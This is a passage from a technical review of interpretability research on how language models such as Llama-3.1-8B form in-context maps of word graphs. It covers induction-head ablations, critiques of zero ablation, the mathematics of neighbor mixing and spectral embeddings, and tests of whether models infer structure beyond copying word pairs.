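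Part of the difference from Park and colleagues' result comes from where in the prompt the activations are measured. In Gemma 31B, the activation at the day's name still follows the calendar, and the new order appears only toward the end of the sentence. In the experiment with pairs, the model often has to predict the next day right at a day's name, which may be why both orders appear in the same activations.

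David and Fomin also replaced the activation at one day's name with that of another day. In every trial, Gemma 31B then named the day after the substituted one, using the new order if the prompt had stated it and the calendar order otherwise. This fits the earlier edits to the calendar circle: the activation at the name identifies the day, and the model can apply an order from the context to that day even while the activations stay arranged in calendar order.

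## Switching off attention heads: is the map a tool or a by-product?

With the shuffled weekdays, Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict the new order while its activations still mostly followed the calendar, so a model's predictions can change more than the arrangement of its activations. On the word grid, the two change together, and Park and colleagues concluded that the new arrangement allows the model to perform well. Arditi's *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog-track post at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, argues for a simpler explanation, in which the model copies pairs of words it has already read and the map forms as a side effect. Arditi tested this by switching off the attention heads that do the copying.

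### How an induction circuit copies

Copying uses two kinds of attention head, in different layers. For example, the walk "apple bird milk house apple" goes once around the top left corner of the grid. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "bird" attends to the word just before it and adds a record of that word, "apple", to the activation at "bird". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "apple" gives most of its attention to positions whose record matches the current word, which here means the position of "bird". The head copies "bird" into the activation at the second "apple", which raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

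Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule for induction heads as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, because the heads match positions in the text instead of using a stored table of pairs. For small models without MLPs, they had strong causal evidence that these heads produce most in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, so a test that removes the heads from a large model is useful, even on a single task.

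Any pair of consecutive words copied from a walk on the grid is a valid step. Suppose the walk has left "apple" ten times, six times for "bird" and four times for "house". An induction head that attends equally to all ten successors will put 60% of its weight on "bird" and 40% on "house". Both are valid next words, so all of that weight counts toward rule-following accuracy.

### Finding the heads and removing them

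Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. To find the heads that form induction circuits, Arditi gave the model sequences of 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens again. At position 33, where the repeat begins, an induction head should attend to position 2, which holds the token that came next the first time. The right position is always 31 places back, and a head's induction score is its average attention weight on that position during the repeat. Its previous-token score is its average weight on the previous position. Arditi averaged both scores over 32 sequences and ranked the heads by each.

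The scores measure only where a head attends, but Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their effect, which is to make the repeated token more likely. A high-ranked head could therefore attend to the right place without copying anything useful.

Arditi then used zero ablation, which replaces a head's output with zeros so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. Arditi removed between 1 and 32 of the top heads from each ranking and averaged the accuracy over 16 walks, one starting from each word. As a control, Arditi removed 32 random heads from outside the top 32 of both rankings and repeated this with four different sets.

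| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Without the top induction heads, accuracy is lower but keeps rising as the context grows, whereas without the top previous-token heads it levels off. We would expect this if the model copies pairs. When the top induction heads are removed, weaker ones remain, and they have more pairs to copy as the walk gets longer. But every induction head depends on a record of the preceding word, so removing the heads that write this record disables the whole circuit.

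The abstract of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* on the conference website goes further, stating that task performance "can be fully explained by induction circuits". The ablations show that the model needs these heads, but not that the heads are sufficient. Showing sufficiency would require disabling everything outside the circuit and checking that accuracy stays high. Accuracy without the top 32 induction heads is still 40%, about twice what guessing would give. Lower-ranked induction heads may account for this, but so might some other process.

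### What else zero ablation can damage

Zero ablation may lower accuracy for reasons other than the loss of the information a head carries. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that setting a head's output to zero removes its average output as well as the part that varies with the input. Suppose one entry of a head's output varies between 4 and 6. Replacing it with its average, 5, removes the information but keeps the value in the range that later layers received in training. Replacing it with 0 puts the value outside that range, which may be enough to make those layers' output worse.

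Replacing a component's output with zero can do much more damage than removing its information requires. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". It replaced the output of each attention head or MLP with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, this did 11.1% as much damage as replacing the output with zero. Both methods remove all the information in the output, so the other 89% of the damage came from using zero as the replacement.

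The difference may be smaller in the model Arditi used. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of grade-school math problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered performance by 40.6%, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3%. This is reassuring, although Arditi removed up to 32 heads and tested a different task.

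Arditi's random-head control also helps, because zeroing 32 arbitrary heads reduced performance by only about 5 percentage points. But the random heads came from all layers. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* that previous-token heads are concentrated in the early layers, where any disturbance passes through the rest of the model. A fairer control would zero random heads from the same layers as the target heads.

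Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran such a control on a simple copying task in GPT-2 small, removing one head at a time. The five heads with the largest effects passed easily, since removing one of them did far more damage on average than removing a random head, whether from the same layers or from the whole model. But removing one of these five also lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on addition problems, by an average of about 0.27 compared with 0.41 on copying, and this gap was not reliably larger than the gap for random heads. Heads can therefore pass a random-head control even if much of the damage is not specific to the task. Arditi measured accuracy only on the grid task, so we can't tell how much the ablated model would have lost on other tasks.

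Huang also describes a programming error that is easy to make. The model mixes the outputs of all heads in a layer before adding them to the residual stream, so code that zeroes a slice after the mixing doesn't remove any single head. In Huang's test, the faulty and correct versions shared none of their top five heads. Arditi has published the code for the grid experiments, so others can check it for this error.

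### The map without the predictions

Arditi also repeated the PCA plots after each removal. The words still formed a grid without the top 32 induction heads, but they no longer did without the top 32 previous-token heads. These judgments rest on two-component plots. A numerical measure, such as the correlation between distances in activation space and steps on the graph, would show how much of the map each removal destroyed.

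Removing 32 induction heads probably did not disrupt the whole model, because the first plot still shows the grid at layer 26. We have no similar evidence for the previous-token heads, because removing them damaged both the accuracy and the map.

The map consists of averages, and Arditi looked at the individual activations behind them. The last 200 activations of a 1,400-word walk, plotted in the plane of the map, form separate clusters for the same word depending on which word came before it. Each cluster tends to lie between the averages of the two words. On this pattern, an activation at "bird" would lie toward "apple" if the walk had just come from there, and toward "milk" if it had come from "milk". The point that represents "bird" on the map is the average of such clusters, and few individual activations need to lie close to it. (The post's own examples are "plane math" and "egg math".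 Neither pair is linked on the grid it describes, so the plotted walk may have used a different placement of the words.)

### The by-product argument

Arditi attributes the map to the previous-token heads, which add information about the preceding word to each activation. In a walk, the preceding word is always a neighbor, so over many visits the average vector for each word picks up something from all its neighbors. This draws the vectors of neighboring words together. In a toy model, a single round of this mixing turned random vectors into a grid. The map would then appear whether or not any later layer used it. Accuracy would improve over the same stretch of text because the induction heads have more pairs to copy.

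Ablating the induction heads supports part of this argument. The map survives while accuracy falls, so having a map is not enough for good predictions. But the result doesn't show that the map is unused. If the model used the map through the induction heads to predict the next word, removing those heads would also leave an intact map and poor predictions. Ablating the previous-token heads is just as ambiguous, because it would harm both the map and the accuracy whether the predictions depended on the map or both depended separately on those heads.

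A better test would destroy the map and leave the copying intact. This may be hard even in principle, because the two share information. An induction head finds "bird" through the record that "apple" came before it, and on Arditi's account, averaging such records produces the map. Some of the information in the map is therefore useful for prediction even if the by-product argument is right. The dispute is about whether the model navigates by the map's overall arrangement, which would mean using facts that copying does not use, such as "apple" lying closer to "milk" than to "phone".

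### Removing the map itself

jackransome tried to remove the map directly. The blogger ran ten walks on the same grid and took the first two principal components from each. A three-dimensional subspace captured 93.3% of the variation among these components. Deleting the part of the activations that lies in this subspace lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, averaged over ten prompts of 1,500 words. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. jackransome concludes that the map is not a mere by-product, but a significant part of how the heads contribute to performance.

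The blogger then tried deleting the subspace and also removing what the post calls "copy heads". These appear to be Arditi's previous-token heads, since removing them gives similar accuracies. Accuracy was 28% without the top 32 heads and fell to 20%, about chance, when the subspace was deleted too. So the subspace seems to contain something useful that did not come from those 32 heads.

That something may be the identity of the words. The subspace consists of the directions along which the averages for the 16 words differ most, so deleting it makes the words harder to tell apart. This would make copying worse even if no part of the model used the map. The random subspace is a weak control for this. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain, on average, less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, so deleting them changes almost nothing. A better control would be to delete three directions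 along which the words differ just as much but which don't show the grid. The preliminary experiment by Park and colleagues has the same problem. Moving an activation along the principal components shifted the predictions, but it changes both which word the activation resembles and its place on the map.

Another of jackransome's results fits Arditi's explanation better. With the same words in the same places, different walks produced maps in nearly the same plane. When the words were rearranged, the planes were barely related. The blogger hadn't expected this, but neighbor mixing explains it, because what a word's vector picks up depends on its neighbors. The result also makes it less likely that later layers read a word's coordinates from the map, since the model's weights are fixed and the plane changes with every arrangement. Attention heads might still use the map, because they compare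 activations with one another and could respond to how close two words are.

jackransome presents these results as a way to reconcile the two earlier accounts, but misstates one of Arditi's findings. According to the blogger's summary, removing the induction heads destroyed both the performance and the geometry. In Arditi's experiment the geometry survived that removal, which is the main evidence that a map alone doesn't produce good predictions.

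### One grid and one model

Arditi's ablations cover a single 4 by 4 grid, where copying a word's earlier successor always gives a valid step. The ring experiment is a harder case because its text consists of separate pairs of neighbors. The pair "orange onion" may follow "apple banana", although banana and orange are not neighbors. If nothing in the text marks where a pair ends, a circuit that copied every earlier successor would often predict an invalid step. Repeating the ablations on the ring would show whether the same heads matter there. Arditi also suggests tasks that copying pairs cannot solve, such as the sequences with hierarchical structure that Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) study in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*.

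The accuracies from Llama-3.1-8B are also unlikely to hold for language models in general if the way a model is built can change how much it relies on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order: an ordinary transformer, one that gained depth during training by duplicating layers, and one that ran the same block of layers twice. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt the second and third models more than the ordinary one, both on tasks with examples in the prompt and on predicting words late in a text.

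Arditi found that one kind of head shapes the geometry and the other turns information into predictions, and a similar division seems to hold beyond the grid. Yang and colleagues studied seven models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on classification tasks such as labeling a film review positive or negative after eight examples. Previous-token heads helped separate the activations of inputs with different labels. Induction heads then aligned this separation with the directions that produce the label words.

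Classification, however, depends on the geometry. Yang and colleagues prove that, with two labels, accuracy can't exceed the share of inputs that the best single direction separates correctly in the final layer. So the geometry that previous-token heads help build can be essential for classification, even if the grid is incidental to predicting the next step of a walk.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite both posts and argue that Llama-3.1-8B copies pairs and infers the graph's structure in parallel. Their interventions replaced or shifted whole activations, and they list removing individual heads as a next step.

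## How mixing neighbors draws the graph

The by-product argument in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* depends on the claim that if attention heads keep adding neighbors' vectors to each word's vector, the average vectors should end up arranged like the graph. The arrangement should appear whether or not any later layer uses it. Arditi checked this in a toy model of the grid. A ring of eight words is small enough to work out by hand and shows why the effect occurs.

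### One round of mixing

Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector of 4,096 numbers, the size of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B. PCA of these vectors shows a shapeless cloud. Arditi then added to each word's vector the average of its neighbors' vectors:

new e(i) = e(i) + average of e(j) over all neighbors j of word i

After this one step, PCA shows a clear 4 by 4 grid. The average represents what previous-token heads add over many visits, because each neighbor comes before a word equally often in a long random walk.

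Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular to one another, so the hand calculation can use vectors of length one that are exactly perpendicular. Number the words on the ring from 0 to 7. Mixing gives

new e(0) = e(0) + ½e(7) + ½e(1)

new e(1) = e(1) + ½e(0) + ½e(2)

The difference between them is ½e(0) − ½e(1) + ½e(7) − ½e(2). For perpendicular unit vectors, the squared length of a sum is the sum of the squared coefficients, here 4 × ¼ = 1. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the following squared distances:

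| Steps apart on the ring | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 3 |

Neighbors move closer and all other pairs move apart. The Dirichlet energy falls from 32 to 16, although the sum of squared distances over all 28 pairs rises from 56 to 64.

To see why PCA then draws a ring, give word m the number cos(2πkm/8). These numbers form a wave that goes through k full cycles around the ring. The average of the numbers at a word's two neighbors is always cos(2πk/8) times the word's own number, so one round of mixing multiplies the whole wave by 1 + cos(2πk/8). Slow waves grow and fast ones shrink:

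| Cycles around the ring | Multiplied by | Share of variance before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 29% | 73% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 29% | 2% |
| 4 | 0 | 14% | 0% |

Before mixing, PCA finds seven components with equal variance, so any two explain 29% of the total. After mixing, the first two explain 73%. These are the cosine and sine versions of the one-cycle wave, and together they place the words evenly around a circle. A second round of mixing would raise their share to 89%, and a third to 96%.

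Other graphs have slow patterns too, although these are not simple waves. A grid has two slowest patterns, one running from left to right and one from top to bottom. A graph that extends in three directions has three. This fits the replication by jackransome, who tried several new graph shapes and found a recognizable map for each. One map looked like a flat projection of a three-dimensional object.

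### Spectral embeddings

Park and colleagues reached the same patterns from the Dirichlet energy. If each word i gets a single number z(i) instead of a vector, the energy E(z) of this pattern is the sum of (z(i) − z(j))² over neighbors, with each link counted twice as before.

The lowest-energy pattern of length one, z⁽¹⁾, gives every word the same number and has zero energy. The next pattern, z⁽²⁾, has the lowest energy among patterns of length one perpendicular to z⁽¹⁾, z⁽³⁾ has the lowest among those perpendicular to both, and so on. Plotting each word i at the point (z⁽²⁾(i), z⁽³⁾(i)) gives the spectral embedding, a standard way to draw a graph from its links alone.

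On the ring of eight, the waves with one, two, three and four cycles have energies of 1.17, 4, 6.83 and 8. On a ring, mixing most amplifies the waves with the least energy, so the spectral embedding is the same circle that mixing brings out.

Park and colleagues prove a theorem that connects these patterns to PCA. Let H be the table of word vectors, with one row per word. The singular values of H measure how far the vectors extend along successive perpendicular directions. To keep the words from collapsing to a point, the theorem requires the first s singular values to be at least ε₁, ε₂, …, εₛ respectively, where ε₁ > ε₂ > … > εₛ > 0. If H has the lowest energy possible under these constraints, its leading principal components are z⁽²⁾, z⁽³⁾ and so on, in that order.

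The proof splits the energy into one term per direction:

E(H) = Σ σₖ² E(uₖ)

Here σₖ is the k-th singular value and uₖ is the pattern that the words form along the k-th direction. To keep the total low, the largest required σ must go with the lowest-energy pattern, the next largest with the next lowest, and so on. The lowest-energy pattern is constant, and PCA removes it when it subtracts the mean, so z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ become the first two principal components.

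Park and colleagues compared these patterns with the first two principal components in Llama-3.1-8B, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match:

| Graph | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Hexagonal lattice | 0.745 | 0.755 |

Two unrelated patterns over 16 words would typically score about 0.2, so the match for the grid is very good. The match for the hexagonal lattice is much looser. Squaring 0.75 gives 0.56, so the spectral pattern accounts for only a little over half of each component.

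A good match doesn't show that the model has minimized the energy, because the theorem proves only that minimal energy implies matching components. In the ring of eight, the match is perfect after one round of mixing, yet 27% of the variance is still in higher-energy waves.

### Does the model search for the lowest energy?

Park and colleagues hypothesize that the model internally runs an energy minimization process to find the right structure for the data. The formal version of the hypothesis is much weaker, stating only that the energy of the word vectors at a given layer decreases as the context gets longer.

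The falling energy curves for five models and three graphs support the formal version. So does the weekday experiment, where the energy fell in the components that showed the new order. Lepori and colleagues also found that word vectors generally fit the graph better as the context grows. But at least one measurement doesn't match this pattern. Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured the energy of a 16-word ring in Llama-3.1-8B, divided by the spread of the vectors around their mean. This ratio was 0.785 early in the context and 0.828 ± 0.076 after 1,400 tokens, although the ring was clearly visible in the PCA plot by then.

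Perpendicular vectors would score 1.07 on this measure, and one round of toy mixing would lower that to 0.40. The measured values are between these two, closer to 1.07. The ring can therefore stand out in a plot of two components even though, across all 4,096 dimensions, neighbors are only slightly closer together than other words are and are getting no closer.

For the stronger version, there is the problem that neighbor mixing lowers the energy without any search. The toy model's update can be rewritten as

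new e(i) = 2 × [e(i) − ½ (e(i) − average of its neighbors)]

The part in brackets moves each vector halfway toward the average of its neighbors, and the factor of 2 only changes the scale. On a ring, this is exactly a step of gradient descent on the Dirichlet energy, so it moves the vectors in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) similarly describes attention in general as heat spreading over a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links are attention weights. Tokens with strong links become more alike from layer to layer. In a graph walk, if the attention weights mostly connect words to their neighbors, the same process smooths the vectors over the hidden graph. The energy then falls because of where the heads attend, so we don't need to suppose that the model is looking for a structure.

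### The percolation conjecture

Park and colleagues also used energy minimization to arrive at their conjecture about when the map appears. Suppose the model has seen only some of the links on the ring of eight, so that words 0 to 3 form one chain and words 4 to 7 another. Assigning +1 to every word in the first chain and −1 to every word in the second gives zero energy, because no known link joins a +1 to a −1. This pattern takes the place of z⁽²⁾, and it shows which chain a word belongs to but not the order within the chain. With more separate pieces, more of the leading components show only which piece a word belongs to.

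On this view, a recognizable map needs a large connected piece of the graph. In percolation theory, such a piece forms suddenly once there are enough random links. Park and colleagues suggest that when it forms, the graph becomes visible in PCA and accuracy starts to rise quickly. They cite the break in the slope of the accuracy curves and the power law relating the transition point to the graph's size.

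The conjecture fits the main experiment badly. Each step of a random walk starts where the last one ended, so the links it has crossed always form a single connected piece that grows one word at a time, with no separate clusters to join. Separate clusters can form in the ring experiment, which uses random pairs, but a large piece seems to form too late there to match the rise in accuracy. So the graphs where the model does best don't clearly support the conjecture.

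### Double convergence

The toy model mixes only once. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, analyze a transformer that mixes at every layer. They call the process double convergence. Within each layer, the activations for a word settle toward a fixed vector as the context grows. From layer to layer, the fixed vectors of words that are neighbors in the graph become more similar. Arditi says this theory may be a more complete account of the map.

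Their transformer is simplified. At each layer, the new vector at position k is a weighted sum of the vectors at positions 1 to k, followed by a function σ that stands for the MLP and any rescaling:

u(k) = Σ a(k,j) v(j), then new v(k) = σ(u(k))

In a real model, the attention weights a(k,j) depend on the activations. Yang, Tanaka and Hu treat the weights as given and assume that they follow a pattern determined by the words. For each current word x there is a set of words f(x) that receives attention. Each word in the set receives it in proportion to how often the word has occurred, and the head may not concentrate on the earliest positions. Each layer then combines four kinds of attention:

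- to occurrences of the current word itself,
- to occurrences of its neighbors on the graph,
- to all words,
- to the first token only, where many heads in real models put weight that they don't use for anything else.

Their first theorem concerns a single layer. Suppose the vectors coming into the layer are settling, which means that the vector at position k lies within γ/√k of a fixed vector z(x) for the word x at that position. The theorem proves that the vectors after attention also settle, with probability at least 0.999, to

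z′(x) = Σ π(y) z(y) / Σ π(y)

Both sums run over the words y in f(x), and π(y) is the share of the walk spent at y. For attention to neighbors, the result is a weighted average of the neighbors' vectors. On the grid, "bird" has three neighbors: "milk", "car" and "apple", which have four, three and two neighbors respectively. A random walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbors, so the average for "bird" is 44% "milk", 33% "car" and 22% "apple".

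Putting the four kinds of attention together gives the change from one layer to the next, before σ:

z′(x) = ρ_A z(x) + ρ_B × (weighted average of the neighbors of x) + (a vector that is the same for every word)

The ρ terms weight the different kinds of attention. The shared vector has no effect on PCA, which subtracts the mean. The remaining terms form the toy model with adjustable weights, repeated at every layer.

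The second theorem describes the result after many layers. Let V contain the latest activation of each word after layer L, in a context of n words. Let X be a set of the smoothest patterns on the graph, leaving out the constant one, and let Y be the rougher patterns. Then, with probability at least 0.99,

lim (L → ∞) lim (n → ∞) ‖V D^½ Y‖ / ‖V D^½ X‖ = 0

D^½ adjusts for how strongly each word is linked to others. The fraction compares how much of the vectors lies in rough patterns with how much lies in smooth ones. It shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each layer, as long as the MLPs don't amplify the rough patterns enough to cancel the smoothing.

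Mixing neighbors recovers a ring or a grid only if each word's own vector stays in the mixture. On the ring of eight, averaging the neighbors alone multiplies the four-cycle wave by −1, so it keeps its full strength, while the one-cycle wave shrinks to 0.71 of its size. Yang, Tanaka and Hu leave residual connections, which carry the old vector forward, out of their main proof, and show in an appendix that adding them back can slow convergence. On these graphs, residual connections also keep the fastest-varying pattern from dominating.

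### How well the theory fits

Yang, Tanaka and Hu compared their predicted patterns with the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B after about 2,400 tokens on the grid, and the two look very similar. They also tested the assumption about attention and found that more than 72% of the model's attention weight goes to the current word, its neighbors or the first token.

This result is encouraging, but the test is less demanding than it sounds. On the 4 by 4 grid, a head that spread its attention evenly over the whole context would put about 28% on the current word and its neighbors. Attention to the first token also counts toward the total, although it mixes nothing. And the test checks only which words receive attention, while the first theorem requires each neighbor to receive its proper share at every position.

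Previous-token heads don't meet that requirement, because at any one position they give all their weight to a single neighbor, however long the context is. The activations for "bird" therefore stay grouped by the preceding word, as Arditi observed, and never converge to one vector. The average over the groups still behaves much as the theory predicts, so the theory may describe the class means better than the individual activations.

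The theory does explain why the energy falls without reaching zero. A search for the lowest energy would not explain this, because giving every word the same vector easily brings the energy to zero. In the ring of eight, smoothing moves the words onto a circle, where neighbors are still some distance apart. With each pair counted once, the squared distances between neighbors start at 29% of the total over all pairs (16 of 56), drop to 12.5% after one round (8 of 64), and approach 7% after many rounds. Yang, Tanaka and Hu found a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B after rescaling the vectors to the same overall size at each layer. The total energy fell through the layers, while the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose. However, they measured the change across layers, whereas Park and colleagues hypothesized that energy falls as the context grows.

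Yang, Tanaka and Hu's explanation of the grid's narrow edges is less convincing, because it relies on unequal weights that the effect doesn't need. Park and colleagues attribute the distortion to how often the walk visits each word. Yang, Tanaka and Hu reply that visits matter because they set the weights in the average, so the model in effect smooths over a graph with unequal links. In the ordinary spectral embedding of the grid, all four rows are equally wide. In the limit of the weighted average, the outer rows are about 5% narrower than the middle ones. Repeating Arditi's update, which counts all neighbors equally, makes them about 10% narrower, so it is enough that words at the edge have fewer neighbors to average.

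The theory also predicts that models will tolerate occasional errors in the context, because random errors add mostly rough patterns. Yang, Tanaka and Hu tested this by making the walk jump to a random word in 1% of its steps. They counted invalid steps over the last 500 tokens, both in the input and in the model's predictions. The input still contained errors, but with enough context the model's predictions had none.

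Copying would produce the same result. In 1,400 steps on the grid, a walk takes each valid step about 29 times on average, whereas a particular invalid pair rarely occurs at all. A model that predicted the most frequent successor of the current word would therefore almost never repeat an error. The experiment confirms the prediction, but it isn't evidence for smoothing over counting pairs.

### Why does the map appear late?

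Arditi objects to the by-product account. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, so if their mixing produces the map, the map should be visible early. But in Park and colleagues' plots, the grid is still forming after 400 tokens.

Park and colleagues pool the last 50 tokens of 16 walks at every context length, so the class means after 200 tokens include as many visits as those after 1,400. The change in the plots must therefore come from the activations themselves, rather than from averaging over more visits. The number of visits would matter in a single short walk, because a class mean needs many visits before it contains all of a word's neighbors.

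Double convergence offers a reason for this. If heads attend to a word's neighbors wherever they occurred earlier, each activation contains an average over many occurrences, and this average improves with context. The bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the position, so it falls by a factor of 2.6 between 200 and 1,400 tokens. Induction heads are the obvious candidates because they attend to earlier successors of the current word, but the grid survived the removal of the top 32 of them. Weaker induction heads or other heads could be doing this averaging. jackransome also inferred that other heads help build the map, because deleting the map's subspace and removing the top two copy heads lowered accuracy more together than either did alone. However, accuracy is only indirect evidence about what builds the map.

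The map may also be there early without being visible in PCA. Word vectors already differ in meaning before any mixing, and if these differences are larger than the graph pattern, they fill the first two components. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, the energy reaches its minimum within the first few dozen words, long before the grid is easy to see, which suggests that the map does form early. One could test this by plotting the activations from the first 200 tokens along the PCA axes found after 1,400 tokens. If the grid appeared, the timing would no longer count against mixing by previous-token heads.

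### Does mixing erase the old meaning?

Yang, Tanaka and Hu use their theory to explain why words on the grid seem to lose their original meaning. They treat a word's meaning as a combination of patterns over the graph, some smooth and some rough. With more layers and context, the rough patterns fade, and the parts of the meaning they carried are "effectively erased". This agrees with the ring of foods, where "apple" and "orange" are close together in an early layer and far apart in a later one.

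Whether a pattern is smooth or rough, however, depends on the graph. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains mathematically how circles, such as the one formed by the weekdays, arise in training. If the frequency with which two words occur together depends only on their distance around a ring, the principal components of the word vectors are waves around that ring. The weekday circle is therefore the slowest wave when the days are in calendar order, but in a shuffled order it can be a fast wave, which mixing should suppress.

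Suppose the new ring moves three days forward at each step, from Monday to Thursday to Sunday and so on. On this ring, the calendar circle is a wave with three cycles, the most that seven words allow. Park and colleagues presented the ring as random pairs, so a day follows one of its new neighbors only half the time. Mixing therefore multiplies a wave with k cycles by 1 + ½cos(2πk/7). One round of mixing shrinks the calendar circle to 0.55 times its size and enlarges the new ring to 1.31 times its size, so the ratio of the new ring's variance to the calendar circle's grows almost sixfold.

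In Llama-3.1-8B, the calendar circle nevertheless remained in the first two components, and the new ring appeared in the next two. This is inconsistent with erasure but consistent with a small amount of mixing, if the calendar circle started out much larger than the new ring. The result doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which describes the limit of infinitely many layers, because the model has only 32. But the weekday result shows that the limit can be a poor guide to a real model when the original pattern is strong. The old differences between unrelated words may also survive in components that the grid plots leave out, so those plots alone can't show that any meaning has been erased.

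### What the simplified models leave out

The toy model adds a neighbor's vector unchanged. A real attention head first multiplies it by a learned matrix, and Arditi notes that a single head's matrix can't leave the vector unchanged, because it has low rank. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head's output spans at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions.

Mixing draws the graph only if the copied vector points partly in the same direction as the original. Suppose that, on the ring of eight, the heads write the neighbors' average at full length into dimensions that the words' own vectors don't use. The squared distance is then 2.5 between words two steps apart and 3 between all other pairs, including neighbors. Neighbors are no longer the closest pairs, and the largest component is the four-cycle wave, which puts every other word on the same side.

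The directions for the current word and the previous word are probably somewhat separate, since an induction circuit works only if later heads can distinguish "the previous word was apple" from "this word is apple". But Arditi also found that individual activations tend to lie between the averages for the current word and the previous one, which suggests that the directions overlap to some extent. Measuring this overlap for the actual previous-token heads would directly test the neighbor-mixing account.

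Yang, Tanaka and Hu's theory allows for learned matrices and MLPs, provided they treat smooth and rough patterns evenly enough. They prove that any invertible linear map meets the basic definition of this condition, though one that stretches some directions far more than others could still break the convergence. Actual MLPs are nonlinear and can respond to particular words. An MLP that responded to "Monday" by adding calendar information at every layer would restore the pattern that attention was smoothing away.

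Both models also start from a given attention pattern. Yang, Tanaka and Hu don't explain why a trained model attends to neighbors on a graph it has never seen, and they name analyzing training as a next step.

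## Tests of whether the model infers more than word pairs

Neighbor mixing can produce the map as a side effect, so the map alone doesn't show whether a model has inferred the graph's structure or only recalls which words followed which. Steps that never appeared in the text can distinguish the two, because only a model that has inferred the graph could predict them.

Three groups have run experiments that seem to test whether the model does more than copy word pairs. They move a word to another place on the map, withhold some pairs from the text, or transfer activations between texts about different graphs.

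### Moving a word to another place on the map

Park and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depend on a word's coordinates. In the activation of the last word in the context, say "apple", they changed only the values along the first two principal components. They replaced these with the values for another word, say "phone", averaged over its occurrences in the last 200 tokens. If the model relies on these coordinates, it should now predict "code" or "mango", the neighbors of "phone". In each of 1,000 random contexts, they moved the last word to every other node. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's top prediction was a neighbor of the new node.

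| Change to the activation | Grid | Ring | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% | 7% |
| Random vector | 16% | 17% | 6% |
| Two components | 57% | 61% | 30% |
| Three components | 68% | 77% | 42% |

The score with no change is above zero because different words can share neighbors. On the grid, for example, "house" and "bird" are next to both "apple" and "milk".

The coordinates clearly influence the predictions, but copying could also produce this result. Shifting "apple" along the principal components also makes it resemble "phone", so an induction head would attend more to the words that followed "phone" and copy them. If the change comes late in the network, the activation at "phone" already contains much of the model's prediction for the next word, and the new values may carry that prediction over directly.

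The gain from the third component also fits this explanation. Two coordinates are enough to place a word on a ring, but adding a third raised the score for the ring from 61% to 77%, possibly because it adds information about which word the activation represents.

The random vector is a weak control because it does little to make one word resemble another. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in their experiments on removing the map in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. Their random control accounts for general damage, but not for the loss of other information that the task needs. Park and colleagues call their method "rather rudimentary" and the causal relationship incomplete. A more informative test would move the activation to a node with a neighbor that had never come directly before or after it in the text.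 A model that only copied word pairs would have no basis for predicting that neighbor.

### Straighter paths through activation space

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, studied how activations move from one word to the next in Google's Gemma-2-27B. Let x(k) be the activation at position k in some layer. The step to the next position is v(k) = x(k+1) − x(k), and the curvature is the angle between two successive steps:

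c(k) = arccos( v(k+1)·v(k) / (‖v(k+1)‖ ‖v(k)‖) )

The curvature of a sequence's path is the average of this angle over the sequence. Straightening at a layer is the curvature in the first layer minus the curvature in that layer. For example, suppose three successive activations are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the first layer, so the path turns by 90 degrees. If they are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) in a later layer, the path turns by 45 degrees there, and the straightening is 90 − 45 = 45 degrees.

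The measure is based on the idea that a model could predict the next activation by extending a straight path. Hosseini and colleagues found the most straightening in the middle layers for ordinary prose, and much less when they shuffled the words.

They then gave the model walks of up to 1,024 words on a 6 by 6 grid, with five-word test walks inserted. With little context before the test walk, the model gave neighbors and non-neighbors similar logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. With a long context, neighbors received much higher logits than non-neighbors, and the path through the test walk was straighter. The difference in straightness was 0.75 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

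To check for copying, Hosseini and colleagues ran a version in which the same test walk had already occurred once, early in the long context. This made almost no difference to the neighbors' logits (d = 0.10) or to the straightening (d = 0.007). They conclude that the model draws on a learned representation of the graph rather than relying solely on copying.

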